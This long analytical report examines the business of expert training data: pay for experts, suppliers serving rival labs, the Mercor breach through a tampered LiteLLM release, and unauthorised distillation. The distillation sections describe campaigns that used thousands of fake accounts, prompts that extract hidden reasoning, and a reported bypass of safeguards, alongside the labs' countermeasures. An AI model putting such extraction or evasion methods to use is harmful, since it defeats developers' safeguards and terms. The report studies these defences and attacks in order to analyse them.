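The argument for giving experts a share starts from non-rivalry, meaning that data can be reused without being used up. The lawyer is paid once for ten hours of work, but a supplier can sell the rubric several times and a lab can use it to train model after model, some of which may then compete with her for work. Jones and Tonetti mention economists who treat data as labour and suspect that technology firms use their market power to underpay for it. Experts cannot negotiate the terms and may not name the buyers, which is at least consistent with that suspicion.

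The reply is that the lawyer sold a service at an agreed price and gets paid even if the model learns nothing from her rubric. Architects and ghostwriters often work on the same basis. A share of the model's revenue would also be nearly impossible to calculate, since labs struggle to detect the effect of a whole batch of tasks, let alone one person's work.

That last objection rules out a share of model revenue but not a share of resales, because a supplier knows how many copies it has sold. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lab pays $1,125 for an exclusive rubric, of which the lawyer gets a flat fee of $750, and that a non-exclusive copy costs a quarter as much. If the lawyer instead took two thirds of each non-exclusive sale, she would earn about $1,125 from six buyers and about $560 from three. She would earn more than the flat fee only if more than four labs bought the rubric, and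 there are only about half a dozen large buyers.

Many experts would sensibly prefer the fee. A fairer contract might combine the two, guaranteeing payment for the hours worked and adding a smaller percentage of every sale after the first. This would cost suppliers little on exclusive work but take a significant part of their profit on off-the-shelf data, where the extra margin comes from.

Experts are in a weak position to bargain for rights to their data. American labour law gives employees the right to bargain together but excludes independent contractors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on prices. Pending lawsuits over whether data workers are employees could change that. If the workers win, they would gain the right to form a union. The law would also generally treat their employer as the author of what they write, so they would no longer hold the original copyright, though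 they had already signed it away.

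## Suppliers that serve rival labs

The supplier that organised the work on a rubric knows who ordered it and why, regardless of who owns the rubric. The largest suppliers work for several competing labs at once, so each has information about its customers that their rivals would want.

### What a supplier learns from an order

Suppose a lab orders 2,000 tasks in which an accountant prepares consolidated accounts, combining a parent company's books with those of its foreign subsidiaries. The details of this order are typical.

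| Part of the order | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|
| The subject | The lab's model is weak at consolidated accounts, and the lab wants to fix this |
| The difficulty, stated as how often the current model may pass | How good an unreleased model already is |
| Sample rubrics and instructions to reviewers | What the lab counts as good work and how it grades it |
| The delivery date | Roughly when the next round of training starts |
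| A second, larger order | The first batch helped |

A repeat order may be the most valuable of these clues. Labs struggle to measure whether a batch of data improves a model, and a rival that knew about a repeat order would have a good hint that the data helped, without having to train a model on it.

Suppliers often learn more about a lab's work than what is in its order. Scale AI's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products to work on, according to Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report. Experts who write requests that a lab's current model can't handle also learn where that model fails, possibly before its release.

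Even if a confidentiality agreement forbids the supplier to pass on one lab's files, a project manager can start work with the next lab already knowing that consolidated accounts are in demand.

Each supplier sees only the orders it receives, and a weakness is of little interest to rivals a few months after a lab fixes it. The Information reports that some labs, such as Anthropic, have tried many start-ups, and that individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts, while OpenAI has a central data team that manages suppliers. When a lab spreads its orders among more suppliers, each one learns less about the lab's work, but more companies hold information that could leak.

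### Why labs share suppliers anyway

A lab that wants 100 tax lawyers next week may need them for only a month. To hire them itself, the lab would have to advertise, interview and check backgrounds, and by then its researchers might want something else. A supplier may already have the lawyers signed up.

A supplier that serves several labs can also spread the cost of recruiting each expert. If it spends $1,000 to find and vet a lawyer who then works 40 hours for one lab, recruitment adds $25 to the cost of each hour. If she works 40 hours for each of three labs, it adds about $8.

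The larger saving probably comes from swings in demand. Suppose six labs each need 100 tax lawyers in one month out of four, at random. If each lab kept its own, they would need 600 in total, and most would be idle most of the time. A shared supplier with 300 lawyers could meet every request in about 96 percent of months. (These figures are illustrative.)

That calculation assumes that the labs' needs are unrelated. If all six labs learn from a new benchmark that their models are bad at tax, they may all want lawyers in the same month, and the supplier will have half as many as they need.

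### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a nonvoting 49 percent stake in Scale AI. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, about twice its previous valuation. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. He took roughly ten employees with him, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026).

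Google was Scale's largest customer. It spent about $150 million there in 2024, 17 percent of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties and was already talking to Scale's competitors. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave. The sources said labs competing with Meta feared exposing their research priorities to it.

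OpenAI also left Scale, but it may have done so even without Meta's investment. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the company had begun winding down its work with Scale before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could provide. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

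Competitors quickly announced gains. Handshake's chief executive said demand had tripled overnight, and the head of Labelbox, another supplier, predicted hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both had an interest in encouraging customers to leave. The evidence for Mercor is better. A source quoted by Metz said it was already taking over some of OpenAI's work. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, though that growth began before the Meta deal.

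Scale dismissed 200 employees, about 14 percent of its staff, in July 2025. By November its finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, was saying that Scale still did business with all its customers and that its data business had grown every month since the Meta deal. CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025) reports that Scale's website did not list OpenAI, Google or xAI as customers. Both could be true, since a lab can keep a small contract after moving most of its work elsewhere.

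Scale AI's *Scale's next era* (2026) calls 2025 the company's best year for revenue and says the data business had become profitable. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024. However, a spokesperson had earlier told CNBC that the 2024 figure was also close to $1 billion, so growth was between almost zero and 15 percent. Meta is both a shareholder and a customer, so some of that growth may have come from Meta. Scale survived losing customers, but it fell behind as Mercor's sales multiplied.

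Since then Scale has put more of its money into building AI applications for businesses and governments. In August 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, previously chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. The Next Web's *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (2026) interprets the appointment as a further move in that direction. Estrada (2026), in *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel*, gives $29 billion as Scale's latest confirmed valuation.

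In early December Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that works with leading labs, though it says it is still investing in that business. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI and Google among the labs this team helps. That conflicts with the reports from 2025, unless the two companies kept or resumed some of their work with Scale.

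### The breach at Mercor

Mercor's customers' secrets turned out to be at risk even though no lab owns half of the company. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP broke into Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and obtained the login details of a programmer who maintained LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a free software component that developers use to connect their applications to AI models. The hackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM that collected passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them. These versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor says it was one of thousands of companies affected.

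The Next Web lists what the hackers took from Mercor, based on court filings and the hackers' own claims:

- 939 gigabytes of source code for Mercor's platform
- a 211-gigabyte database of users
- about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents

The files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed responsibility and began auctioning the data.

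The labs were also worried because Mercor held their criteria for selecting data, their labelling instructions and other details of how they train models. Public reports don't establish whether the hackers obtained any of this. But OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists computer screenshots among the exposed material. A screenshot taken while an expert is working may well show the lab's task, so the software that suppliers use to monitor contractors can create a second copy of a customer's confidential material.

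The first class action over the breach came on 1 April, and there were at least seven by 23 April. SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* lists negligence, breach of privacy and breach of an implied contract among the main claims. One suit also alleges that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

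Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and 茄子 reports that it had not resumed by late July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic declined to comment. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers, and Mercor's revenue kept growing.

Labs left Scale over something Meta might do, but stayed with Mercor after hackers had broken in. Leaving Scale kept future orders away from a competitor. The labs had less reason to leave Mercor, since doing so wouldn't recover the stolen files and the same attack could have hit any supplier that used LiteLLM. They may also have stayed because they couldn't find enough experts elsewhere. Meta, the only lab known to have stopped working with Mercor, already owned half of another supplier, Scale.

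### Bargaining over price

Model developers paid Mercor roughly $559 million in the first half of 2026, which was 91 percent of its revenue, while all other customers paid $55 million. If six labs each paid an equal share of the $559 million, losing one would cost Mercor 15 percent of its revenue, about the share that Google represented at Scale. A supplier can survive such a loss, but a customer of that size can push hard for lower prices. It can also leave quickly, since two people told Reuters that the structure of data-labelling contracts would let Google move its work fast.

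Labs can also threaten to do the work themselves. Foody told Reuters in 2025 that many labs wanted to hire their own data labellers to keep their data secure, though he had a commercial interest in saying so because Mercor sells the technology to recruit them. Faisal also says that the biggest labs are doing more data work in-house, but gives no figures. Mercor's growth in 2026 suggests that any such hiring has mostly supplemented outside orders rather than replaced them.

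An in-house team is most useful for work a lab needs all year, such as reviewing programming tasks, and for projects too secret to outsource. It is least useful for short-term work, such as a month of tax law questions. If courts enforced it, the two-year ban in Mercor's terms of service would also keep customers from hiring away its experts.

Suppliers can charge more when several labs want the same experts. Suppose a supplier has the only 30 available experts in reinsurance, who will work for $120 an hour, and one lab values their time at $400 an hour. If no other lab wants them, that lab can bargain for a price not far above $120, because the experts would otherwise be idle. If a second lab also wants all 30 and values their time at $300 an hour, the first has to pay at least $300 to get them.

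The supplier keeps that extra money only if the experts can't get it for themselves. Many can register with several suppliers, so a long shortage should eventually raise their pay. Mercor's gross margin did rise between 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but cheaper reviewing by AI could explain that as easily as stronger bargaining could.

### When owning a supplier pays

One standard argument for vertical integration, where a company owns its supplier, is that it removes the supplier's markup. Suppose the first task in a batch is worth $2,000 to a lab, each further task is worth $1 less, and every task costs $1,000 to make. A supplier with no competitors would maximise its profit by charging $1,500 per task, and the lab would buy 500 tasks. If the lab owned the supplier, it would order 1,000 tasks, the point at which another task is worth no more than it costs to make. The combined gain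 to the lab and supplier would rise from $375,000 to $500,000.

This example probably overstates the benefit for expert data. Suppliers compete, which keeps markups down, and a lab that negotiates a price for the whole batch can get most of the same gain by contract.

Ownership also helps when one side must invest in something only the other can use. A supplier might spend months building a copy of one lab's internal tools, only for the lab to insist on paying less because nobody else will buy the copy. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that companies often merge to avoid this problem. The problem matters less for most expert work, because a lawyer who can write rubrics for Anthropic can soon learn to write them for Google.

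But the owner may lose the benefits of sharing the supplier. If the other five labs in the tax example leave, the remaining lab has to support 100 lawyers it needs only one month in four. Similarly, Scale became less valuable to Meta as a shared business as soon as Meta's competitors began to leave.

An owner might accept that loss if it could hurt its rivals by refusing to supply them, which economists call foreclosure. Partial ownership makes this more tempting because the owner bears only part of the lost profit but keeps the whole benefit of weakening a rival. If Scale had refused Google's planned $200 million of orders, it would have given up about $66 million in gross profit, assuming its margin was about the same as Mercor's. Meta's 49 percent share of that would have been $32 million, which is trivial for a company that forecast at least $115 billion in capital spending for 2026.

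However, Meta had no votes, so it could not order the supplier to refuse rivals. A refusal would also have achieved little, because foreclosure works only when rivals cannot buy elsewhere, and Google could buy from Surge AI, Turing, Handshake or Mercor.

Spying is the more realistic danger, because it requires only access to a supplier's orders, not a shortage of suppliers. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data and had no product integration with Meta, and no public report shows that Meta saw another lab's orders. But customers couldn't easily check, and they could avoid the risk by leaving. Scale's promise was evidently not enough for Google, though an independent auditor with access to Scale's systems might have reassured some customers.

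### Do suppliers have the labs over a barrel?

The optimistic case for suppliers is that labs need experts in ever more fields and can't recruit them all, but The Information says these start-ups seem to lack any long-term defence against competitors. Contracts are worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, so a new supplier can reach $10 million in annualised revenue fairly quickly. Low barriers to entry help labs, which can try a newcomer whenever an established supplier raises its price.

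The departures from Scale support the second view. Scale had a large platform and thousands of experts, but it couldn't keep its biggest customer once that customer had a reason to leave. Mercor's experience after the breach gives some support to the first view. It kept OpenAI as a customer but lost Meta, so it was far from being able to dictate terms to the labs. The labs depend on suppliers as a group much more than on any one of them.

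Permanent staff might give a supplier an advantage that is harder to copy. Handshake AI's 800 or so full-time experts can learn a lab's standards over many projects, and they can't leave at short notice for a better-paid job with a competing platform. This strengthens Handshake's position during a shortage, but the staff are expensive in a slump. If each costs $150,000 a year, Handshake has to pay $120 million a year even if labs stop ordering.

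Training environments are another possible advantage, because a supplier can reuse the software after the experts have finished their work. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up in which Foody had personally invested. Dina raises the question of a conflict of interest. Foody says Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

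At the prices labs pay, 200 such copies would cost $4 million to $60 million, depending on how detailed they are. That would deter a small competitor but not a leading lab, and the cost should fall as models get better at writing software. The purchase also protects Mercor if labs change what they buy. 茄子 notes that some researchers expect environments to replace human feedback for certain kinds of training.

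Mercor and Scale are both trying to depend less on labs. In its fundraising papers, Mercor names the financial companies Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers, and forecasts that AI start-ups and large businesses will together bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. It also plans an office in Asia, where it hopes to attract Chinese developers among others, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Scale expects its applications business to become its main source of revenue. These plans suggest that neither company is sure it can keep the labs as customers.

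Mercor's enterprise work creates a new conflict, though. The company encourages businesses to train their own open-weight models, which could reduce what they spend on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The more this work succeeds, the more reason Mercor's largest customers, which still provide most of its revenue, will have to treat it as a competitor.

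## Copying expert data through a model's answers

A lab can bind its suppliers to secrecy and still give away part of what it paid them for, because it sells access to the finished model. A model trained with the lawyer's rubric for contract reviews learns to warn about automatic renewal and to give clause numbers. A competitor who never sees the rubric can send that model 10,000 contracts, collect the memos and train another model to write similar ones. If each memo has 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $15, the memos cost $300, plus the charge for reading the contracts. The lab paid about $1,125 for the rubric alone. (The figures are illustrative.)

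Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, uses "teacher" for the model that gives the answers and "student" for the model that learns from them. Labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that OpenAI and others offer business customers tools for distillation, and that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher. Labs object to distillation without permission, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as "systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to build or improve another.

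Some copying happens without any campaign. People post chatbots' answers on the web, and other labs collect them with the rest of the public text. DeepSeek acknowledged that its own pre-training data included such answers.

### What the reasoning adds to the answer

In the acidosis case, a student model trained only on the final answer learns the dose for one patient. The teacher model's reasoning would also show why the full textbook dose is dangerous, and that explanation applies to many other patients.

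In Anthropic's programming test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent (许, 2026, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*). The gap is 43 of the benchmark's 500 problems, too large to be chance. Many of the benchmark's problems are faulty, but both students faced the same ones. OpenAI similarly found that, for coding and defensive security work, students learned more from exact traces than from high-level summaries, even after some reinforcement learning (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

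Both labs hide their models' reasoning, so these results suit them. Hwang and colleagues found that a model learned about as well from traces with the middle removed. Their finding may differ from the labs' results because they kept the original wording of the beginning and end, whereas a summary replaces all of it. Neither lab's comparison covers law or medicine. Neither includes a student trained on answers alone, so a student that scores 71.8 percent may still have learned a great deal from the summaries.

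### Protections and their costs

Labs guard against this copying mainly by showing users a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, and blocking requests that try to obtain the rest. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Each lab measured its own defences, mostly against methods it already knew about. Distillers can also use a less protected model, so copying across the industry has probably fallen by less than these figures suggest.

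Customers also lose something when a model's reasoning is hidden. O'Shei, a developer, argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge plans would have the same complaint, since a summary of the reasoning may leave out a doubtful step that a doctor would have caught.

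Other safeguards inconvenience developers. Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts (those that connect to its models through software) edit the conversation around stored reasoning. For its newest models, this rule applies to all API accounts. Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses and offers alternatives, but some developers have had to change their products. Its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, which could still mean several hundred per million. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, including those blocked by mistake.

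Account checks also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes stricter verification for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because fraudsters had exploited those programmes most. According to 许, the company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At $15 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $15 million. Anthropic admits that a lab has a financial reason to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers.

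Contracts add a legal barrier. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use a model's output to build competing models, and Anthropic's help page states that large-scale illicit distillation is "prohibited by our Usage Policy and Terms of Service". But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a company that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms. American copyright law also offers little protection for text that a model wrote. The terms probably restrain honest firms most, since distillers who use fake accounts have already decided to ignore them. A legal software startup that wants to train a small model on Claude's contract reviews, for example, has to ask whether its product competes with Anthropic's.

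### Accusations and counterclaims

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other labs, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its reply. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

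The numbers have since grown. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of further campaigns since February. The table gives Anthropic's counts for five of them, with daily averages calculated from the period each count covers. The last count comes from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

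| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and its exchanges over two weeks in July numbered 15 times that. Not every exchange became a training example, though. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies. Some of those requests contained companies' internal documents and code. If that is right, the customers lost control of their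 records to Anthropic as well as to the AI company they knew they were using.

The American government has backed the labs. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House warning in April. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. They alleged that the activity had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign, begun in early July, to extract its models' reasoning. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that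 it offered no hard evidence.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the advisory, and most of the public answers have come from the Chinese government. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that on 27 July the commerce ministry said "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models". This is probably true, because many Chinese models are open-weight and some licences, including DeepSeek-R1's, expressly allow distillation. But such licensed copying does not rebut the charge of copying without permission. In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*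 (Chen and Li, 2026).

There are two questions about the accused labs, and the evidence is much better on the first, which is whether they queried Claude at scale. Anthropic cites internet addresses, payment patterns and account details that matched senior Moonshot staff, and says that in some cases other companies saw the same activity. Outsiders can't inspect those records, but the allegations are specific enough that a false one would embarrass Anthropic.

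It is far less clear how much Claude contributed to the resulting models. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said in July that American officials had shown no evidence for their claims about that model, and some pointed to its technical innovations. Anthropic maintains that Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, a claim that supports its campaign for export controls. Only the accused labs could measure Claude's contribution, by training the same model with and without the harvested data.

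Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, explains that existing export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. Just Security published a proposal for the government to use its existing powers in stages. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plans would frighten Chinese labs. A lab that sued would have to rely mainly on contract, fraud or computer-misuse law, against defendants whose staff and assets are mostly in China. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in July that technology could also address the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about attacks.

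### When a supplier's tasks come from the labs' own models

Some cases without fake accounts are harder to judge. Suppose a supplier has Claude, GPT and Gemini draft accounting tasks, pays an accountant to correct them, and sells the results to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whether OpenAI is distilling Claude depends on what Claude contributed to the tasks.

| What Claude wrote | What OpenAI's model learns from | Distillation of Claude? |
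|---|---|---|
| The reference answer, used as an example | Claude's answer | Yes |
| The rubric | Its own attempts, scored by Claude's criteria | Partly |
| The task, with tests by a human engineer | Its own attempts, scored by a program | Barely |
| A failed attempt, used to show the task is hard | Its own attempts | No |

Claude may know that a parent company must remove sales between its subsidiaries because Anthropic once paid accountants to write criteria about it. If Claude puts that criterion into a new rubric for OpenAI, the knowledge passes to OpenAI's model, even though that model never reads Claude's text. The accountant who corrects the rubric may not change much. In the tutoring study by He and colleagues, experts who checked and edited a model's draft hardly improved it. OpenAI could therefore pay expert rates for a rubric that is mostly Claude's output.

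A ban on using a model's output to develop competing models plausibly covers the supplier, even though it trains no models itself, because its customers train them. The supplier could sell Claude's drafts back to Anthropic without much trouble, but would need Anthropic's permission to sell them to OpenAI. A buyer that wants to avoid this problem can require suppliers to record which model drafted each part of a task.

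There is little evidence that suppliers sell the same drafts to several labs whose models helped write them. Some workers and suppliers have reportedly passed off machine-written work as experts' own. In the best-documented case of a company using a rival's model to write training tasks, Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, which is a lab and not a supplier, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. None of these cases shows a supplier selling the same drafts to several labs. Doing so would be easy and hard for a buyer to detect, so it probably happens to some extent, but nobody has published a measure of it.

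### Is copying unfair?

Labs complain that distillers take the benefit of expensive work without paying for it. This complaint is serious for expert data, because if a rival can get most of the value of a rubric for a few cents, a lab has less reason to order the next one, and the lawyer who would have written it loses ten hours' pay. Suppliers' sales show little sign of this so far, since Mercor's grew rapidly during the period when Anthropic counted millions of exchanges with distillers.

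Critics answer that the labs trained on other people's writing without asking. BestHub's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese AI Labs of Large-Scale Distillation Attack* cites the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The comparison is partly fair, but Anthropic's legal trouble came from how it obtained the books, and a judge accepted the training itself as fair use. By the same reasoning, the labs' best objection to distillers is to the fake accounts, stolen payment cards and broken contracts. A company that defends its right to train on any book it has bought can't easily call it theft when others train on answers they have paid for.

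Copying also spreads useful abilities cheaply. A clinic that can't afford a leading model, or is in a country where its developer doesn't sell it, may be able to run an open-weight student that learned from one. But the student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can help a student towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic competes with the companies it is warning about, but its claim is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task and the student's developer has to add refusals separately.

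### What distillation leaves behind

The competitor with the 10,000 memos still has no rubric, hidden tests or environment. The student can imitate the teacher on ordinary contracts, but its developer has no independent way to tell whether a new memo is better than the teacher's. The student also picks up the teacher's faults. OpenAI's later models, for example, picked up earlier models' habit of mentioning goblins.

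Distillers have tried to fill this gap by using the teacher model as a grader. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model, and Zhipu used Claude to judge its models' outputs and filter training data. A teacher used this way can replace some of what a supplier sells. But it can't reliably reward work that is better than its own judgement, it has no more information about unpublished rules as a grader than it had as a teacher, and the lab that owns it can cut off access at any time.

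A distiller also needs a new teacher whenever the old one falls behind. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concludes that Chinese labs "can never get ahead of us" by distilling, which would be true of a lab that did nothing else. But a lab with its own tasks and graders can keep improving a distilled model through reinforcement learning, and that model could overtake its teacher.

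## Whether expert data protects a lab or a startup from competitors

Distillation copies much of a model's skill but not the tasks and graders that produced it. Labs, startups and their investors often treat these as a lasting advantage. They are one only if the data noticeably improves the product, rivals cannot soon buy or copy that data, and it stays useful as base models (the models that further training starts from) improve. If using the product also produces more data, the leader's advantage can grow. Labs and application companies differ on each of these points.

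### How much companies gain from their own models

Application companies provide better evidence that expert data improves a product. Most start from an open-weight model, so they can publish scores from before and after their own training.

Cursor, the coding product made by Anysphere, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team trained the base model on more text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

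Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, trained SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 on later Kimi models. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company tripled its number of training environments for SWE-2 and used earlier versions of the model to find weaknesses in its verifiers. It based the smaller SWE-2 Flash on Inkling-Small from the American company Thinking Machines.

Law has the best-documented cases outside coding. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, trained its first model, Tenet, from Kimi K3 with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The training data combined synthetic material, public legal text and examples that attorneys labelled, according to Enterprise DNA.

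The table gives scores in percent.

| Model (2026) | Base model | Test | Base | After training | Best general model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 (March) | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 (GPT-5.4) |
| SWE-1.7 (July) | Kimi K2.7 Code | FrontierCode 1.1 | 30.1 | 42.3 | 46.5 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Tenet (August) | Kimi K3 | Legal Agent Benchmark | 10.8 | 19.7 | – |
| SWE-2 (September) | Kimi K3 | FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 (GPT-6 Astra) |
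| SWE-2 Flash (November) | Inkling-Small | FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 27.7 (Claude Haiku 5.5) |

The SWE-1.7 scores come from *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), the SWE-2 Flash scores from *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (Cognition, 2026), and the Tenet scores from *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* (Plushcap).

Harvey's benchmark counts a piece of legal work as done only if it meets every criterion, so Tenet still fails four tasks in five. Fireworks AI puts Tenet's running cost at $5.92 a task, compared with $5.62 for the base model. Dividing these costs by the models' success rates gives about $30 per successful task for Tenet and about $52 for the base model.

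The gains look real, but each company achieved them on a test it wrote itself. Composer 2 scored 73.7 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test. Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1 percent on the same test, but Moonshot's own figure is 73.0 percent, which would mean almost no improvement. Outside measurements are more favorable to the next version, Composer 2.5, which Artificial Analysis ranked third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

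None of these companies has published how much of the gain came from experts. Much of Cursor's training material needs little expert time. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one method in which a model deletes a feature from working software, and the task is to rewrite the feature so that the old tests pass. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The coding gains in the table therefore reflect the whole training programme, and expert data may account for only a small part of them.

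Published work in medicine and finance mostly describes research models, such as the query rewriter that Vanguard trained using about 100 expert judgements. Both fields also have older cases in which general models overtook specialist ones. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a model from scratch on text that was about half financial, and GPT-4 soon beat it on several financial tests. The same year, Microsoft researchers used carefully written prompts to get better results from GPT-4 on medical exams than Google had from Med-PaLM 2, which it had adapted for medicine. All of these models are obsolete, but general models could still overtake specialist ones.

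The evidence that expert data protects labs is only indirect. On FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's own test, the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score between 43.8 and 47.3 percent, ahead of every model Cognition has trained. Those labs buy a lot of expert data, but they also have much more computing power than Cognition, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

### How soon a rival could match the data

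A rival could probably build something similar to FrontierCode within six months. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers each spent over 40 hours on every task they wrote. The first version has 150 tasks, so writing them took more than 6,000 hours. Divided among 20 people, that is 300 hours each, or about two months of full-time work. The six-month estimate also allows time to recruit maintainers and check their work.

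Competitors can imitate a lab's commissioned data fairly easily, since even an exclusive contract leaves the same experts free to write similar tasks for a rival. Exclusivity therefore only delays competitors. The delay may be worth paying for if the lab needs a lead only until its next model, but it is a poor basis for a valuation that assumes ten years of high profits.

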